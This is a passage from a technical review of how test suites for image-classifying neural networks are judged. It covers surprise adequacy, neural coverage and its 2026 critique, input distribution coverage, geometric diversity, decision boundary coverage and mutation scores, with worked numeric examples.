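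The choice of layer matters just as much. In the 2018 study, LSA computed on the first activation layer of the MNIST classifier separated C&W images with an AUC of 0.995. On the last hidden layer the AUC was 0.380, so the adversarial images tended to look less surprising than ordinary ones. In the 2023 study, the last hidden layer gave the best result in only 17 of 57 combinations of model, attack and version of surprise, although researchers often choose it because deeper layers represent more abstract features. Testers therefore can't rely on a fixed rule for choosing the layer.

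To evaluate surprise coverage, Kim and colleagues added altered images to the original test sets in steps. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they added 1,000 images from each of five attacks. For Dave-2, they added three groups of 700 images with changed lighting or black rectangles hiding part of the scene. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, before and after all the additions.

| Criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Dave-2 |
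|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 66.2 → 69.9 | 63.9 → 64.7 | 79.6 → 83.5 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 70.6 → 78.7 | 33.4 → 43.1 | 36.2 → 42.3 |
| Surprise coverage, LSA | 34.1 → 71.0 | 34.3 → 80.0 | 38.8 → 61.0 |
| Surprise coverage, DSA | 46.0 → 74.2 | 64.8 → 80.3 | not applicable |
| Surprise coverage, MDSA | 53.5 → 82.2 | 31.1 → 72.6 | 45.2 → 73.5 |

Surprise coverage rises far more than neuron coverage and *k*-multisection coverage, but not more than every counting criterion. Strong activation coverage rose from 13.2% to 69.8% on MNIST and from 8.4% to 54.7% on CIFAR-10, more than any version of surprise coverage, though it gained less on Dave-2. These gains only partly support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that surprise coverage is more sensitive to added inputs than the other criteria. They also find that surprise coverage correlates with the older criteria, except neuron coverage.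 As with the *DeepGauge* experiments, the correlation is not very informative without a comparison with suites enlarged by the same number of unaltered images. Most of the increase in surprise coverage on CIFAR-10 comes from a single attack, BIM-B. Adding its images raised likelihood-based coverage from 39.8% to 78.9%, so a suite can score well by including many degrees of one unusual distortion.

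Kim and colleagues used ImageNet to test how LSA and MDSA scale. They did not compute DSA or surprise coverage. Computing either score with all 1.2 million training images took more than four hours, mostly because every image had to go through the model. With a random 10% of the training images, MDSA took about 27 minutes, but its ranking of the test images had a correlation of only 0.75 with the ranking from the full training set. With 30%, the correlation was 0.96. LSA failed altogether at 10%.

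In 2018 they reported that choosing extra training images from a wider range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial images by up to 77.5% in relative terms, from about 16% to 29%. In 2023 the widest range gave the best result in 39 of 66 configurations, but the differences were mostly small and followed no consistent pattern. In the case that had produced the 77.5% gain, accuracy was now 24.6% with the narrowest range and 28.9% with the widest. They now caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining, since the model would not necessarily benefit from learning an unfamiliar image.

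### Computing cost and random variation

Computing DSA requires comparing each new trace with the stored ones, so doubling both the training set and the test suite roughly quadruples the work. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) rewrote the code to process many traces at once. On a desktop computer, the time for 10,000 MNIST test images fell from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds.

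They also tried storing only part of the training set, by choosing traces at random, keeping the least surprising ones, or removing near-duplicates. Keeping a third of the traces, either at random or by removing near-duplicates, reduced DSA's ability to detect adversarial images by less than 1%. Random selection was the simplest method and worked slightly better than the others on images with realistic corruptions. But MNIST is a small, clean dataset, and Kim and colleagues found a larger loss on ImageNet, so a sampling rate that works for digits may not work elsewhere.

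Weiss and colleagues also found a second problem, which faster code does not solve. They trained the same MNIST network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training, and measured how well surprise separated ordinary from altered images in each copy.

| Altered images | DSA, mean AUC | DSA, standard deviation | LSA, mean AUC | LSA, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.924 | 0.014 |
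| Corrupted | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.779 | 0.008 |

Across the 100 networks, the AUC for LSA on adversarial images ranged from 0.882 to 0.963, so a researcher who trained only one could report a mediocre result or a very good one by chance. Weiss and colleagues advise computing LSA on several independently trained models and averaging the values. Averaging makes research comparisons more reliable, but it is less helpful to a team that deploys one model and needs to know which inputs are surprising for that model. Weiss and colleagues didn't measure how much surprise coverage varied across the networks.

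Both scores also did worse on the corrupted images, which had changes such as altered contrast, than on the adversarial ones. Cameras produce corruptions like these far more often than adversarial changes, so results from adversarial images probably overstate how well surprise would work in practice.

### Latent space class dispersion

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, proposed a simpler distance score, LSCD. Instead of searching for nearest neighbours, it computes the centre of each class by averaging the activation traces of its training images in the last fully connected layer. The score for class *i* is the average distance of that class's test images from the centre:

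LSCDᵢ = (1 / |sᵢ|) · Σ dist(cᵢ, s)

The sum runs over the traces *s* of the test images in class *i*, |sᵢ| is the number of those traces, and cᵢ is the class centre. The suite's LSCD is the mean of the class scores. If one class has two test images at distances 1 and 3 from its centre, and another has two at distances 2 and 6, the class scores are 2 and 4, and LSCD is 3.

LSCD uses the true class of each test image, whereas DSA uses the predicted one. When the model mistakes a 4 for a 9, DSA compares the image with other images that the model classified as 9, so the surprise score may be low. LSCD measures the image's distance from the centre of the 4s, which is likely to be large. Because LSCD requires labelled images, testers can't use it to decide which images to label.

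Vekariya and colleagues tested LSCD on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They added effects such as fog, rain and blur to test images and kept the altered images that the model got wrong. LSCD rose from 25 to about 57 on MNIST, from 6 to 11 on SVHN and from 56 to about 188 on GTSRB. Distance-based surprise coverage fell on SVHN, from 0.62 to about 0.51, even though the model got more than 90% of the altered images wrong. LSCD took 2 minutes 45 seconds for all the models in the study, while the faster version of surprise coverage took over 100 minutes.

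The paper's main result is a correlation of 0.87 between LSCD and mutation score over 129 mutants, which are copies of a model with deliberately introduced faults. The correlation for distance-based surprise coverage was 0.25. The paper concludes that LSCD could replace mutation testing, which requires training many faulty models.

Their figures do not support going that far. Mutation score here means the share of test images on which one mutant and the original model disagree, rather than the usual share of mutants that a suite exposes. Plain accuracy correlated with it more strongly than LSCD did, at −0.95. The original models classify 93% to almost 100% of the ordinary test images correctly, so when a mutant disagrees with the original, the mutant is usually wrong. A tester with the labels needed for LSCD can compute accuracy with almost no extra work. Each correlation is also computed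 over 40 to 47 mutants of one network, so much of the variation comes from the models rather than the test suites.

LSCD also lacks the properties of a coverage criterion because it is an average, so adding a test can lower the score. In the example, adding a third image at a distance of 1 to the first class lowers that class's score from 2 to 1.67. A suite of only bizarre, misclassified images would score higher than the same suite with a thorough set of ordinary images added.

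### Neural coverage

Surprise adequacy and LSCD measure distances from the training data. Neural coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2023, measures the spread of the test suite's own activations. They designed it to meet eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It describes the continuous output of each neuron precisely, without dividing it at thresholds.
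2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It analyses how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It considers where those outputs are dense and where they are sparse.
5. It can incorporate knowledge from the training data.
6. Software can compute it with matrix operations, which run fast on graphics processors.
7. Software can update it efficiently as new tests arrive.
8. It has no settings for the tester to choose.

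According to Yuan and colleagues, no earlier criterion meets all eight requirements. Requirements 1 and 8 address the weaknesses of neuron coverage and *k*-multisection coverage, whose scores change with the threshold or the number of sections. Requirement 2 addresses the case of the red-nosed clown, which a test suite can miss even if it activates the nose neuron and the red neuron separately.

For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs over the test suite, meaning the average squared distance from their mean. For two neurons, covariance measures whether they vary together. It is the average of the product of their distances from their means, so it is positive if both tend to be high at the same time, negative if one is high when the other is low, and zero if neither pattern prevails. A layer with *m* neurons has an *m* × *m* covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal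 and the covariances elsewhere. NLC adds up the absolute values of all the entries and divides by their number:

NLC of a layer = (1 / m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The score of the whole network is the sum over its layers.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. One test produces outputs of 1 and 2, and a second test produces −1 and −2. The variances are 1 and 4, and the covariance is 2. The four entries of the covariance matrix are therefore 1, 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 9, so the layer's NLC is 9/4, or 2.25.

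### The 2026 critique of the formula

In their 2026 critique, Kim and colleagues accept that the eight requirements are useful but argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Two of the five critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped create surprise adequacy, a competing criterion. Most of their objections are mathematical, though, so readers can check them.

Two of their objections, discussed earlier, are that NLC has no maximum and that adding tests can lower it. Ignoring the tests that lower it prevents the drop but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets 20 times and recomputed NLC for three networks. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest values as a percentage of the highest.

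| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
| MobileNet | 0.84% | 8.74% |

These are worst cases, and for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 the standard deviation was only about 1% of the mean. But if two suites differ by 5% on ImageNet, the order of the tests could determine which one scores higher. Always running the tests in the same order gives a repeatable number, but the order is still arbitrary. Computing the covariance over the whole suite at once removes the order effect, but then adding tests can lower the score again.

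They also object that adding up the matrix discards the information that made covariance attractive. They compare two possible matrices for a layer of three neurons:

| | Variance of each neuron | Covariance of 1 and 2 | Covariance of 2 and 3 | Covariance of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Matrix B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In A, neuron 2 varies with both of the others. In B, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 varies independently. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC gives both the same score. It also counts every covariance twice, because the covariance of neurons 1 and 2 equals that of neurons 2 and 1.

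NLC can also be higher for a suite that tests fewer combinations. In the two-neuron example, outputs of (1, 2) and (−1, −2) gave a score of 2.25. Adding tests with outputs of (1, −2) and (−1, 2) completes the set of high and low combinations. The variances remain 1 and 4, but the covariance drops to zero and NLC falls to 1.25. The smaller suite scores higher because the two neurons always move together in its tests. Finding the error in the clown example requires a test that breaks the usual pattern, but adding such tests can lower NLC.

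Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the matrix, which reflects the volume that the activations fill. The determinant distinguishes their two matrices (56 for A and 48 for B) and ranks the two-neuron suites correctly (0 for the two tests and 4 for all four). They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and that scores can still fall and still have no maximum. The determinant is zero whenever a neuron's output never changes or a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. One inactive ReLU neuron would therefore give the whole layer a score of zero, however good the tests were.

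Finally, Kim and colleagues object to adding the layers' scores together. In every model and dataset they examined, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total, because its outputs vary on a much larger scale. NLC is therefore close to a score for the last layer alone. Yuan and colleagues set out to combine information from all layers, although one could defend the result on the grounds that deep layers represent the most meaningful features. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, as ordinary coverage tools do for each file or function.

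### Ranking test suites by assumed quality

The critique also challenges the experiments that favoured NLC. Nobody knows the true adequacy of a test suite for a neural network, so Yuan and colleagues built suites whose ranking they considered obvious and checked which criteria reproduced it.

One of their comparisons concerns diversity. They repeatedly added random noise to 100 images from a test set of 10,000, producing one suite of 10,000 images and another of 100,000. They assumed that the original test set should score highest and the smaller noisy suite lowest. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how it is measured, since images that look alike to a person can produce different activations. They compared the average distribution of activations in each suite with that of the full CIFAR-10 test set. Noisy suites made from 100 well-chosen or randomly chosen images came close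 to the full set's distribution, while suites made from 100 similar images did not.

This reply is only partly convincing, because two test suites can have similar average activations even if one shows thousands of different objects and the other shows only 100. The reply does establish that the answer depends on which 100 images one starts with.

Yuan and colleagues also compared how well the criteria reflect a test suite's power to reveal faults. They expected suites of adversarial images to score above the ordinary test set. They also altered 1,000 test images with the same attack methods, but too weakly to change the model's predictions. They expected this suite to score below the full test set, since it was smaller and caused no new errors. Only NLC ranked the suites in the expected order.

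Kim and colleagues argue that the supposedly weak suite may be quite strong, because the alterations push images towards the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different model is more likely to predict a different class. They tested this with 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The original test set exposed 44 of them, and a suite of altered images with unchanged predictions exposed 46.

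A two-mutant difference is too small to show that the altered suite is better. Kim and colleagues also describe altering the original test set rather than a sample of 1,000 images, so their suite may not have had the size disadvantage that Yuan and colleagues built into theirs. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumed ranking, which weakens the argument that NLC is better because it reproduces that ranking.

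Their more general objection is that a test suite's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test can trigger a bug while covering very little code, and a large suite can cover nearly all the code without triggering any bugs. Similarly, a suite of only adversarial images might expose many failures but leave most normal situations untested, so it shouldn't be expected to have higher coverage than a broad test set.

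They propose building a series of test suites, each containing all the tests of the previous one, so that a later suite cannot be weaker. They then propose measuring how strongly a criterion responds. They also recommend comparing criteria on real faults that developers have made, or on artificial ones until a good collection of real ones exists.

### What neural coverage can still be used for

Kim and colleagues still accept NLC as a guide for generating tests, where its lack of a maximum matters less. They do not object to the design of Yuan and colleagues' experiment on guiding test generation. However, NLC may steer a generator towards extreme outputs in the last layer, because these raise the score most.

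They also think NLC could be useful for comparing test suites, as long as the tester accounts for the fact that adding tests can lower it. Computing the covariance over each complete suite would avoid the order effect, and using suites of equal size would make the comparison fairer. Reporting the layers separately would keep the last one from dominating, but one suite may then score higher in one layer and lower in another, so the scores would not give an overall ranking.

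## Criteria based on inputs and on decision boundaries

Every criterion described so far needs the activations of a particular trained model. Retraining the model can change a test suite's score even if the images stay the same, and a team that buys a model from a supplier may have no access to its activations. Some researchers have therefore tried to score the test images themselves, so that the score does not depend on the model.

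Images that no camera would record can also raise activation-based scores. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reviews test-generation tools and finds that none of them check whether the new images follow the training distribution, meaning the range of images that the training set represents. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) used two such tools to generate 2,000 images from CIFAR-10. Three detectors of unfamiliar inputs rejected 155, 314 and 372 of these images. Adding rejected images like these to a test suite could raise its neuron coverage without testing anything the model will meet in use.

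### Input distribution coverage

Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. The synthetic dataset dSprites, for example, consists of white shapes on a black background. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but five features determine every pixel: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Nobody has such a list of features for photographs, so input distribution coverage (IDC) estimates one from the training images.

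The tester first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks separate from the model under test. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of latent numbers, and the decoder produces an approximation of the image from that list. Training requires no labels. It improves the accuracy of the rebuilt images and pushes the latent numbers towards a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

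The next step is to reject test images from outside the training distribution. An encoder produces latent values for any image, even pure noise, so without this step noise would count towards coverage. Dola and colleagues mainly use likelihood regret, which measures how much the probability the autoencoder assigns to an image rises after the encoder is trained briefly on that image alone. The probability rises much more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The tester sets the cut-off using images from other datasets, which the filter should reject.

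Some latent numbers carry almost no information, so IDC drops them. In one autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, only 11 of the 64 latent numbers varied meaningfully with the image. IDC also drops test images whose remaining latent numbers place them unusually close to the centre of the distribution or unusually far from it. If there are five latent numbers and the tester wants to keep 99.99% of the distribution, IDC accepts distances from the centre between 0.25 and 5.22.

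Finally, the tester divides the range of each latent number into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, the cuts fall at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so each interval should contain about a quarter of ordinary images. The score is the share of interval combinations that the suite reaches.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose six latent numbers remain and each has four intervals. An image then becomes a list of six interval numbers, such as (2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 3), and there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible lists. This total grows very quickly as latent numbers are added, so IDC counts smaller combinations, as DeepCT does with neurons. With *k* latent numbers, *p* intervals each, and combinations of *t* latent numbers at a time, the number of targets is:

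targets = C(k, t) · pᵗ

Here C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *k* latent numbers. The six numbers form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of intervals, which makes 240 targets. One image covers 15 of them, or 6.25%.

A second image with the list (2, 3, 1, 1, 4, 2) matches the first in three positions. The first image has already covered the three pairs among those positions, so the second adds only 12 targets and the total rises to 27, or 11.25%. An image that matched the first in all six positions would add no new targets.

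| Latent numbers combined | Targets | Covered by one image | Images needed for 100%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 240 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 20 | 64 |
| 6 (full combinations) | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |

Counting pairs would reveal the missing red-nosed clown if redness and noses each had their own latent variable. It could still miss an error that occurs only when three features appear together, such as a dark coat, rain and a distant pedestrian.

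A combination may lie entirely outside the accepted distances, so no accepted image can reach it. Dola and colleagues count these combinations and leave them out of the total. In the six-number example, every combination is reachable, so the counts above stand. This exclusion only partly solves the problem of impossible targets, because it fails when a latent number does not follow the assumed bell curve. One autoencoder for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, had a latent number whose outer intervals stayed almost empty, so a suite could not realistically reach 100%.

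Once the tester has fixed the settings, IDC has all three properties of a coverage criterion. The decoder can also turn missing combinations into new test images. In a small example with four dSprites images, the filter rejected an all-black one, and the other three covered 11 of the 20 single intervals. Two generated images covered the remaining nine.

Taejoon Byun and Sanjai Rayadurgam proposed the basic idea earlier in a short paper. Their manifold combination coverage also divides the latent numbers of a variational autoencoder into intervals, but it counts combinations of intervals across all the numbers. (The manifold is the thin region of the space of all possible images that contains the realistic ones.) Each image covers exactly one such combination, so 10,000 images could cover all 4,096 in the six-number example. Some of the autoencoders that Dola and colleagues trained have around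 10⁸¹ combinations. The score is then practically zero for any test suite and in effect counts distinct images, like the top-*k* patterns of *DeepGauge*. Dola and colleagues also object that the earlier method keeps uninformative latent numbers, does not exclude unreachable combinations, and counts images from outside the distribution.

### Evidence for input distribution coverage

The dSprites experiment compares adding new kinds of images with adding more images of the same kind, a comparison missing from *DeepGauge*. Dola and colleagues started with a suite containing shapes of two sizes, which had a median three-way coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%. Across all features and autoencoders, new feature values raised coverage more than extra images with existing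 values did in 585 of 750 comparisons.

Rotation was the exception because many of the rotated images were already in the suite, as a square looks the same after a quarter turn. This is arguably the right behaviour for a score based on images.

The evidence about errors is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of test images that a model gets wrong. But they built each suite in a series by adding images to the previous suite, so neither number could fall. Almost any count that grows with the suite would give a correlation close to 1. They also describe the result as a correlation with faults, but they counted individual failures, many of which may share a cause.

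They then compared IDC with activation-based criteria by adding batches of 1,000 generated images to the test sets, after filtering out the unrealistic ones. IDC rose by at least 1% in 20 of 25 cases, compared with 17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 6 for strong activation coverage. The difference between IDC and distance-based surprise coverage was not statistically significant, and a larger increase in coverage doesn't show that the new images expose more faults.

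Another result suggests that a test suite can detect many faults even when its inputs are less varied. Dola and colleagues selected only the MNIST digits that lean to the left. This suite exposed as many mutants as the full test set, but its IDC was 36%, compared with 59% for the full set. Part of that gap must come from the suite's smaller size, since larger random samples also have higher coverage.

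IDC scores depend on the chosen settings as much as neuron-counting scores do. Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals and combinations of three so that no complete test set would score above 80%, which left room to compare suites. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means that 60% coverage has no meaning by itself. Different autoencoders also gave noticeably different scores for the same images, so IDC depends on another trained network instead of the model under test.

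Filtering takes by far the most time. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the largest autoencoder, the whole calculation took about three hours, nearly all of it spent on likelihood regret. Replacing likelihood regret with ODIN, a faster filter, reduced this to about 15 minutes. However, ODIN uses the output scores of a classifier trained on labelled data, so the method loses part of the independence that motivated it.

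*TEASMA* (2023), a methodology for assessing test adequacy, treats excluding unfamiliar images as an advantage because it makes the coverage figure more accurate. The figure is more accurate only if the training set represents the conditions in which the model will work. If a pedestrian detector's training images all show clear daylight, the filter may reject night images as unfamiliar. A daylight-only suite could then reach high coverage, and the night images that would reveal the problem would not count toward it.

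### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, measure how different the images in a suite are from one another. They use VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into a list of features, and rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If *V* is the table with one row per image and one column per feature, geometric diversity is:

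GD = det(V · Vᵀ)

The matrix V · Vᵀ contains a similarity value for every pair of images, and its determinant is the square of the volume that the feature lists span. Suppose two images have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their similarity is 0 and the determinant is 1. If the second image has the features (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.8 and the determinant drops to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For two identical images, the determinant is 0. Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the logarithm of the determinant because the determinant of a large matrix can be too big for a computer to store.

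One duplicate reduces the whole suite's score to zero, so the tester must remove duplicates first. The determinant is also zero if images outnumber features. The default layer of VGG-16 supplies 512 features, so a suite of more than 512 images requires an earlier layer with more features.

Geometric diversity has no fixed target, and adding an image can lower it, so it is not a coverage criterion in the sense used earlier. Two images with features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a score of 1, but adding a third with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) lowers the score to 0.25, even though the new image differs from both. The score is therefore suited to comparing suites of equal size.

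Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked whether geometric diversity responds to variety. They took sets of 100 images from a single class and gradually replaced some of them with images from other classes. Geometric diversity rose steadily with the number of classes. A measure based on file compression did not, and it took about an hour to compute for each set.

To test the link with faults, the study collected the images that a model misclassified and clustered them by their VGG-16 features and their true and predicted classes. Each cluster counted as one fault, which gave 85 faults for one MNIST model and up to 187 for a CIFAR-10 model.

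They checked the clusters by retraining. For each of the ten largest clusters, they added 85% of its images to the training set and tested the retrained model on the remaining 15%. A CIFAR-10 model had misclassified all these images. After retraining, it correctly classified an average of 67% of the held-out images and 28% of the images in other clusters. This difference supports the view that images in the same cluster fail for a shared reason. The improvement on other clusters suggests that the clusters overlap, although retraining on any images may change some predictions.

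The main experiment used 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. Comparing suites of equal size avoids the problem with the IDC correlations. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation with the number of faults across the five sizes.

| Criterion | CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | MNIST, LeNet-5 | MNIST, LeNet-1 | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.32 |
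| Neuron coverage | −0.22 to 0.22 | −0.07 to 0.29 | −0.06 to 0.24 | −0.06 to 0.25 |
| *k*-multisection | −0.04 to 0.19 | −0.13 to 0.19 | −0.03 to 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.36 |
| Top-*k* | 0.00 to 0.36 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.22 |
| Surprise coverage, DSA | −0.08 to 0.24 | −0.10 to 0.30 | −0.25 to 0.17 | −0.19 to 0.15 |

With two more models included, geometric diversity had a positive and statistically significant correlation in all 30 combinations of model and suite size. The seven activation-based criteria together had such a correlation in only 18 of 210 cases. Geometric diversity was also three to five times faster to compute than surprise coverage.

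It is the most consistent of these scores, but its rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.39 is weak, accounting for only 6% to 15% of the variation in the suites' ranking. A team choosing between two suites of 300 images would often find more faults by using the less diverse one.

The result depends on how faults are counted. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images. The positive result appears only after clustering, and the clusters use the same VGG-16 features as the diversity score. A suite that is spread out in those features might reach more clusters for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this for two of the models by clustering all the test images, whether classified correctly or not. Suites that reached more of these general clusters did not contain more faults. This weakens the objection,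 but counting faults with features from a different network would be a more direct test.

Their MNIST models were also unusually inaccurate. LeNet-5 misclassified about 12% of the test images, compared with 1.5% for the LeNet-5 in the IDC study. A random suite of 100 images from the better model would contain only one or two failures for a diversity score to predict.

*DeepGD* (2023) uses geometric diversity to choose images for a test set. Its selections had higher geometric diversity than those of other black-box methods, but because DeepGD selects for that same measure, the result is little evidence about whether the extra variety is useful.

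### Decision boundary coverage

Neither IDC nor geometric diversity accounts for where a model's prediction is likely to change. A decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which a classifier gives both classes the same top score. For example, a digit classifier could label a handwritten shape on the boundary between 4 and 9 as either digit.

Decision boundary coverage measures how many of these boundaries a test suite comes close to. In a simple version, the tester lists every pair of classes, and an image covers the pair formed by its two highest-scoring classes if the gap between their scores is below a limit the tester sets. With a limit of 0.1, an image that scores 0.48 for 4 and 0.45 for 9 covers that pair, while one that scores 0.90 for 4 and 0.05 for 9 covers no pair.

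A model with *c* classes has c(c − 1)/2 pairs, so ten classes give 45 pairs and ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 499,500. Each image covers at most one pair. Even if all 50,000 images in ImageNet's usual test set covered different pairs, coverage would be about 10%. Many pairs may also be impossible to cover with realistic images. A 4 can look like a 9, but a photograph is unlikely to leave a model undecided between a teapot and an aircraft carrier.

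The calculation requires only the model's output scores, not labels or activations. But retraining moves the boundaries, so the result still applies only to one trained model. The criterion also does not account for confident errors. If a model gives a pedestrian a score of 0.99 for "lamp post", the image lies far from any boundary and covers no pair. Like DSA, the criterion requires classes.

### Blind spots, image size and unnamed features

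IDC and geometric diversity can only detect differences that their encoders preserve. VGG-16 was trained on ImageNet photographs, and it may produce nearly identical features for two images that the model under test handles differently. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct whole images, so it can miss small objects. In a colour image of 640 × 480 pixels, a pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 30 pixels tall accounts for 900 of about 920,000 values, or 0.1%. Omitting the pedestrian adds very little to the reconstruction error, so the latent values may be the same whether or not the pedestrian is present.

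Large images also make the autoencoder slower to train. In their ImageNet experiment, Dola and colleagues shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels for the autoencoder but gave them to the classifiers at 224 × 224. An object 20 pixels wide in the larger version is about 3 pixels wide in the smaller one. This may be acceptable when one object fills most of the picture, but small objects could disappear before the coverage calculation.

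A low IDC score is also hard to act on. A missing target might be listed as "interval 3 of latent number 7 with interval 1 of latent number 12", which doesn't describe a scene that a team could go out and record. In dSprites the latent numbers correspond to recognisable features such as position and size, but Dola and colleagues could not rely on this for Fashion-MNIST and split the test images by type of clothing instead. They point out that the score can be computed without names for the features. The decoder can generate the missing image, and CIT4DNN, a method listed in the survey by Guo and colleagues, uses latent combinations to generate diverse and rare inputs. But a generated image still needs a correct label, and someone has to judge whether it is realistic. Coverage of named driving conditions, such as rain at night, avoids this problem because the team knows what to record when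 a combination is missing.

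## Mutation score: how many altered models a test suite exposes

A test suite can cover many neurons, or many combinations of image features, and still give the same results for a good model and a worse one. Mutation testing checks for this by deliberately damaging the model in many different ways and running the suite on each damaged copy, called a mutant. The suite kills a mutant when its results distinguish the mutant from the original, and the mutation score is the share of mutants it kills. If a suite can't distinguish a model from a copy trained with thousands of wrong labels, it would probably also miss wrong labels that got into the training set by accident.

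The method comes from ordinary software, where a tool makes small changes to the code. Replacing "and" with "or" in the two-line program from the first section creates a mutant, which the single test described there does not kill. Testers justify the method by assuming that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble real mistakes. They also assume that tests sensitive enough to detect simple errors will detect more complex ones, which is known as the coupling effect. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) argues that neither assumption carries over straightforwardly to machine learning.

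### Damage before and after training

DeepMutation, a framework from 2018, makes mutants in two ways. Post-training mutation alters a trained model, for example by adding noise to some of its weights, setting a neuron's output to zero, or swapping two neurons in a layer. Pre-training mutation alters the training data or the training program and then trains a model from scratch. This takes much longer, but most real faults also enter a model through its training data or program.

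Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) based the pre-training changes in *DeepCrime* on real faults. They reviewed GitHub issues, posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow and interviews that three earlier studies had collected. They left out faults that crash the program, since any test suite would expose those, and derived 35 mutation operators, or types of change, from the rest. They implemented 24 of these, including mislabelling or removing training data, training for too few rounds, and choosing an unsuitable activation function.

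Most operators also need a strength setting. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, tried 20 older operators at many strengths on four image classifiers and a steering model. For one MNIST classifier, the full test set killed the mutant only after they had removed 25% of the training data. At 99%, even the weakest suite killed it. Changes made after training had a much narrower useful range. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the full test set killed the mutant when they shuffled the weights of 0.1% of the neurons, and every suite killed it at 0.5%. Three operators, including one that only reorders the training data, never produced a mutant that any suite could kill.

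### When a suite kills a mutant

Under DeepMutation's basic definition, a test suite kills a mutant if the mutant gets at least one test input wrong. Almost any useful model gets some inputs wrong, so an unaltered model would usually count as killed too. DeepMutation's mutation score is stricter. For each mutant, it counts the classes with at least one image that the original model classifies correctly and the mutant classifies wrongly. It then divides the total by the number of classes times the number of mutants. With ten classes and five mutants, counts of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 give a score of 25/50, or 0.5.

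This definition does not account for the randomness of training. Two models trained with the same code and data start from different random weights and give different predictions for some images. A mutant's predictions may therefore differ from the original's only by chance.

Jahangirova and Tonella's solution is to compare groups of models. The tester trains the original several times, produces the same number of copies of the mutant, and measures the accuracy of every copy on the test suite. The suite kills the mutant if the two sets of accuracies pass two checks:

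- The p-value is below 0.05. This means that a difference at least this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the damage had no effect.
- The effect size, Cohen's *d*, reaches a minimum. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two mean accuracies divided by the typical spread between runs.

Jahangirova and Tonella set the minimum effect size at 0.2. DeepCrime raises it to 0.5 and by default trains the original model and each mutant 20 times. The effect-size check is necessary because, with enough runs, even a negligible difference in accuracy becomes statistically significant.

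A fixed limit on the drop in accuracy is less reliable than a statistical test. When Jahangirova and Tonella removed training data from a CIFAR-10 classifier, their statistical test counted the mutant as killed. Requiring a 1% drop gave the same result in 64% of the individual runs, and requiring a 5% drop did so in only 16%.

### A worked example

Suppose a team trains a digit classifier five times, then trains a mutant five times with some labels changed. It tests all ten models on 100 clearly written digits and on 100 untidy ones. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with p-values from an ordinary t-test.

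| Suite | Original | Mutant | Difference in means | Cohen's *d* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digits | 98, 99, 99, 100, 99 | 98, 99, 98, 100, 99 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Untidy digits | 90, 92, 91, 93, 89 | 86, 88, 85, 87, 89 | 4.0 | 2.53 | 0.004 |

Of the two sets, only the untidy digits kill the mutant. Training each model just once could have hidden the difference, because the worst original and the best mutant both score 89% on them.

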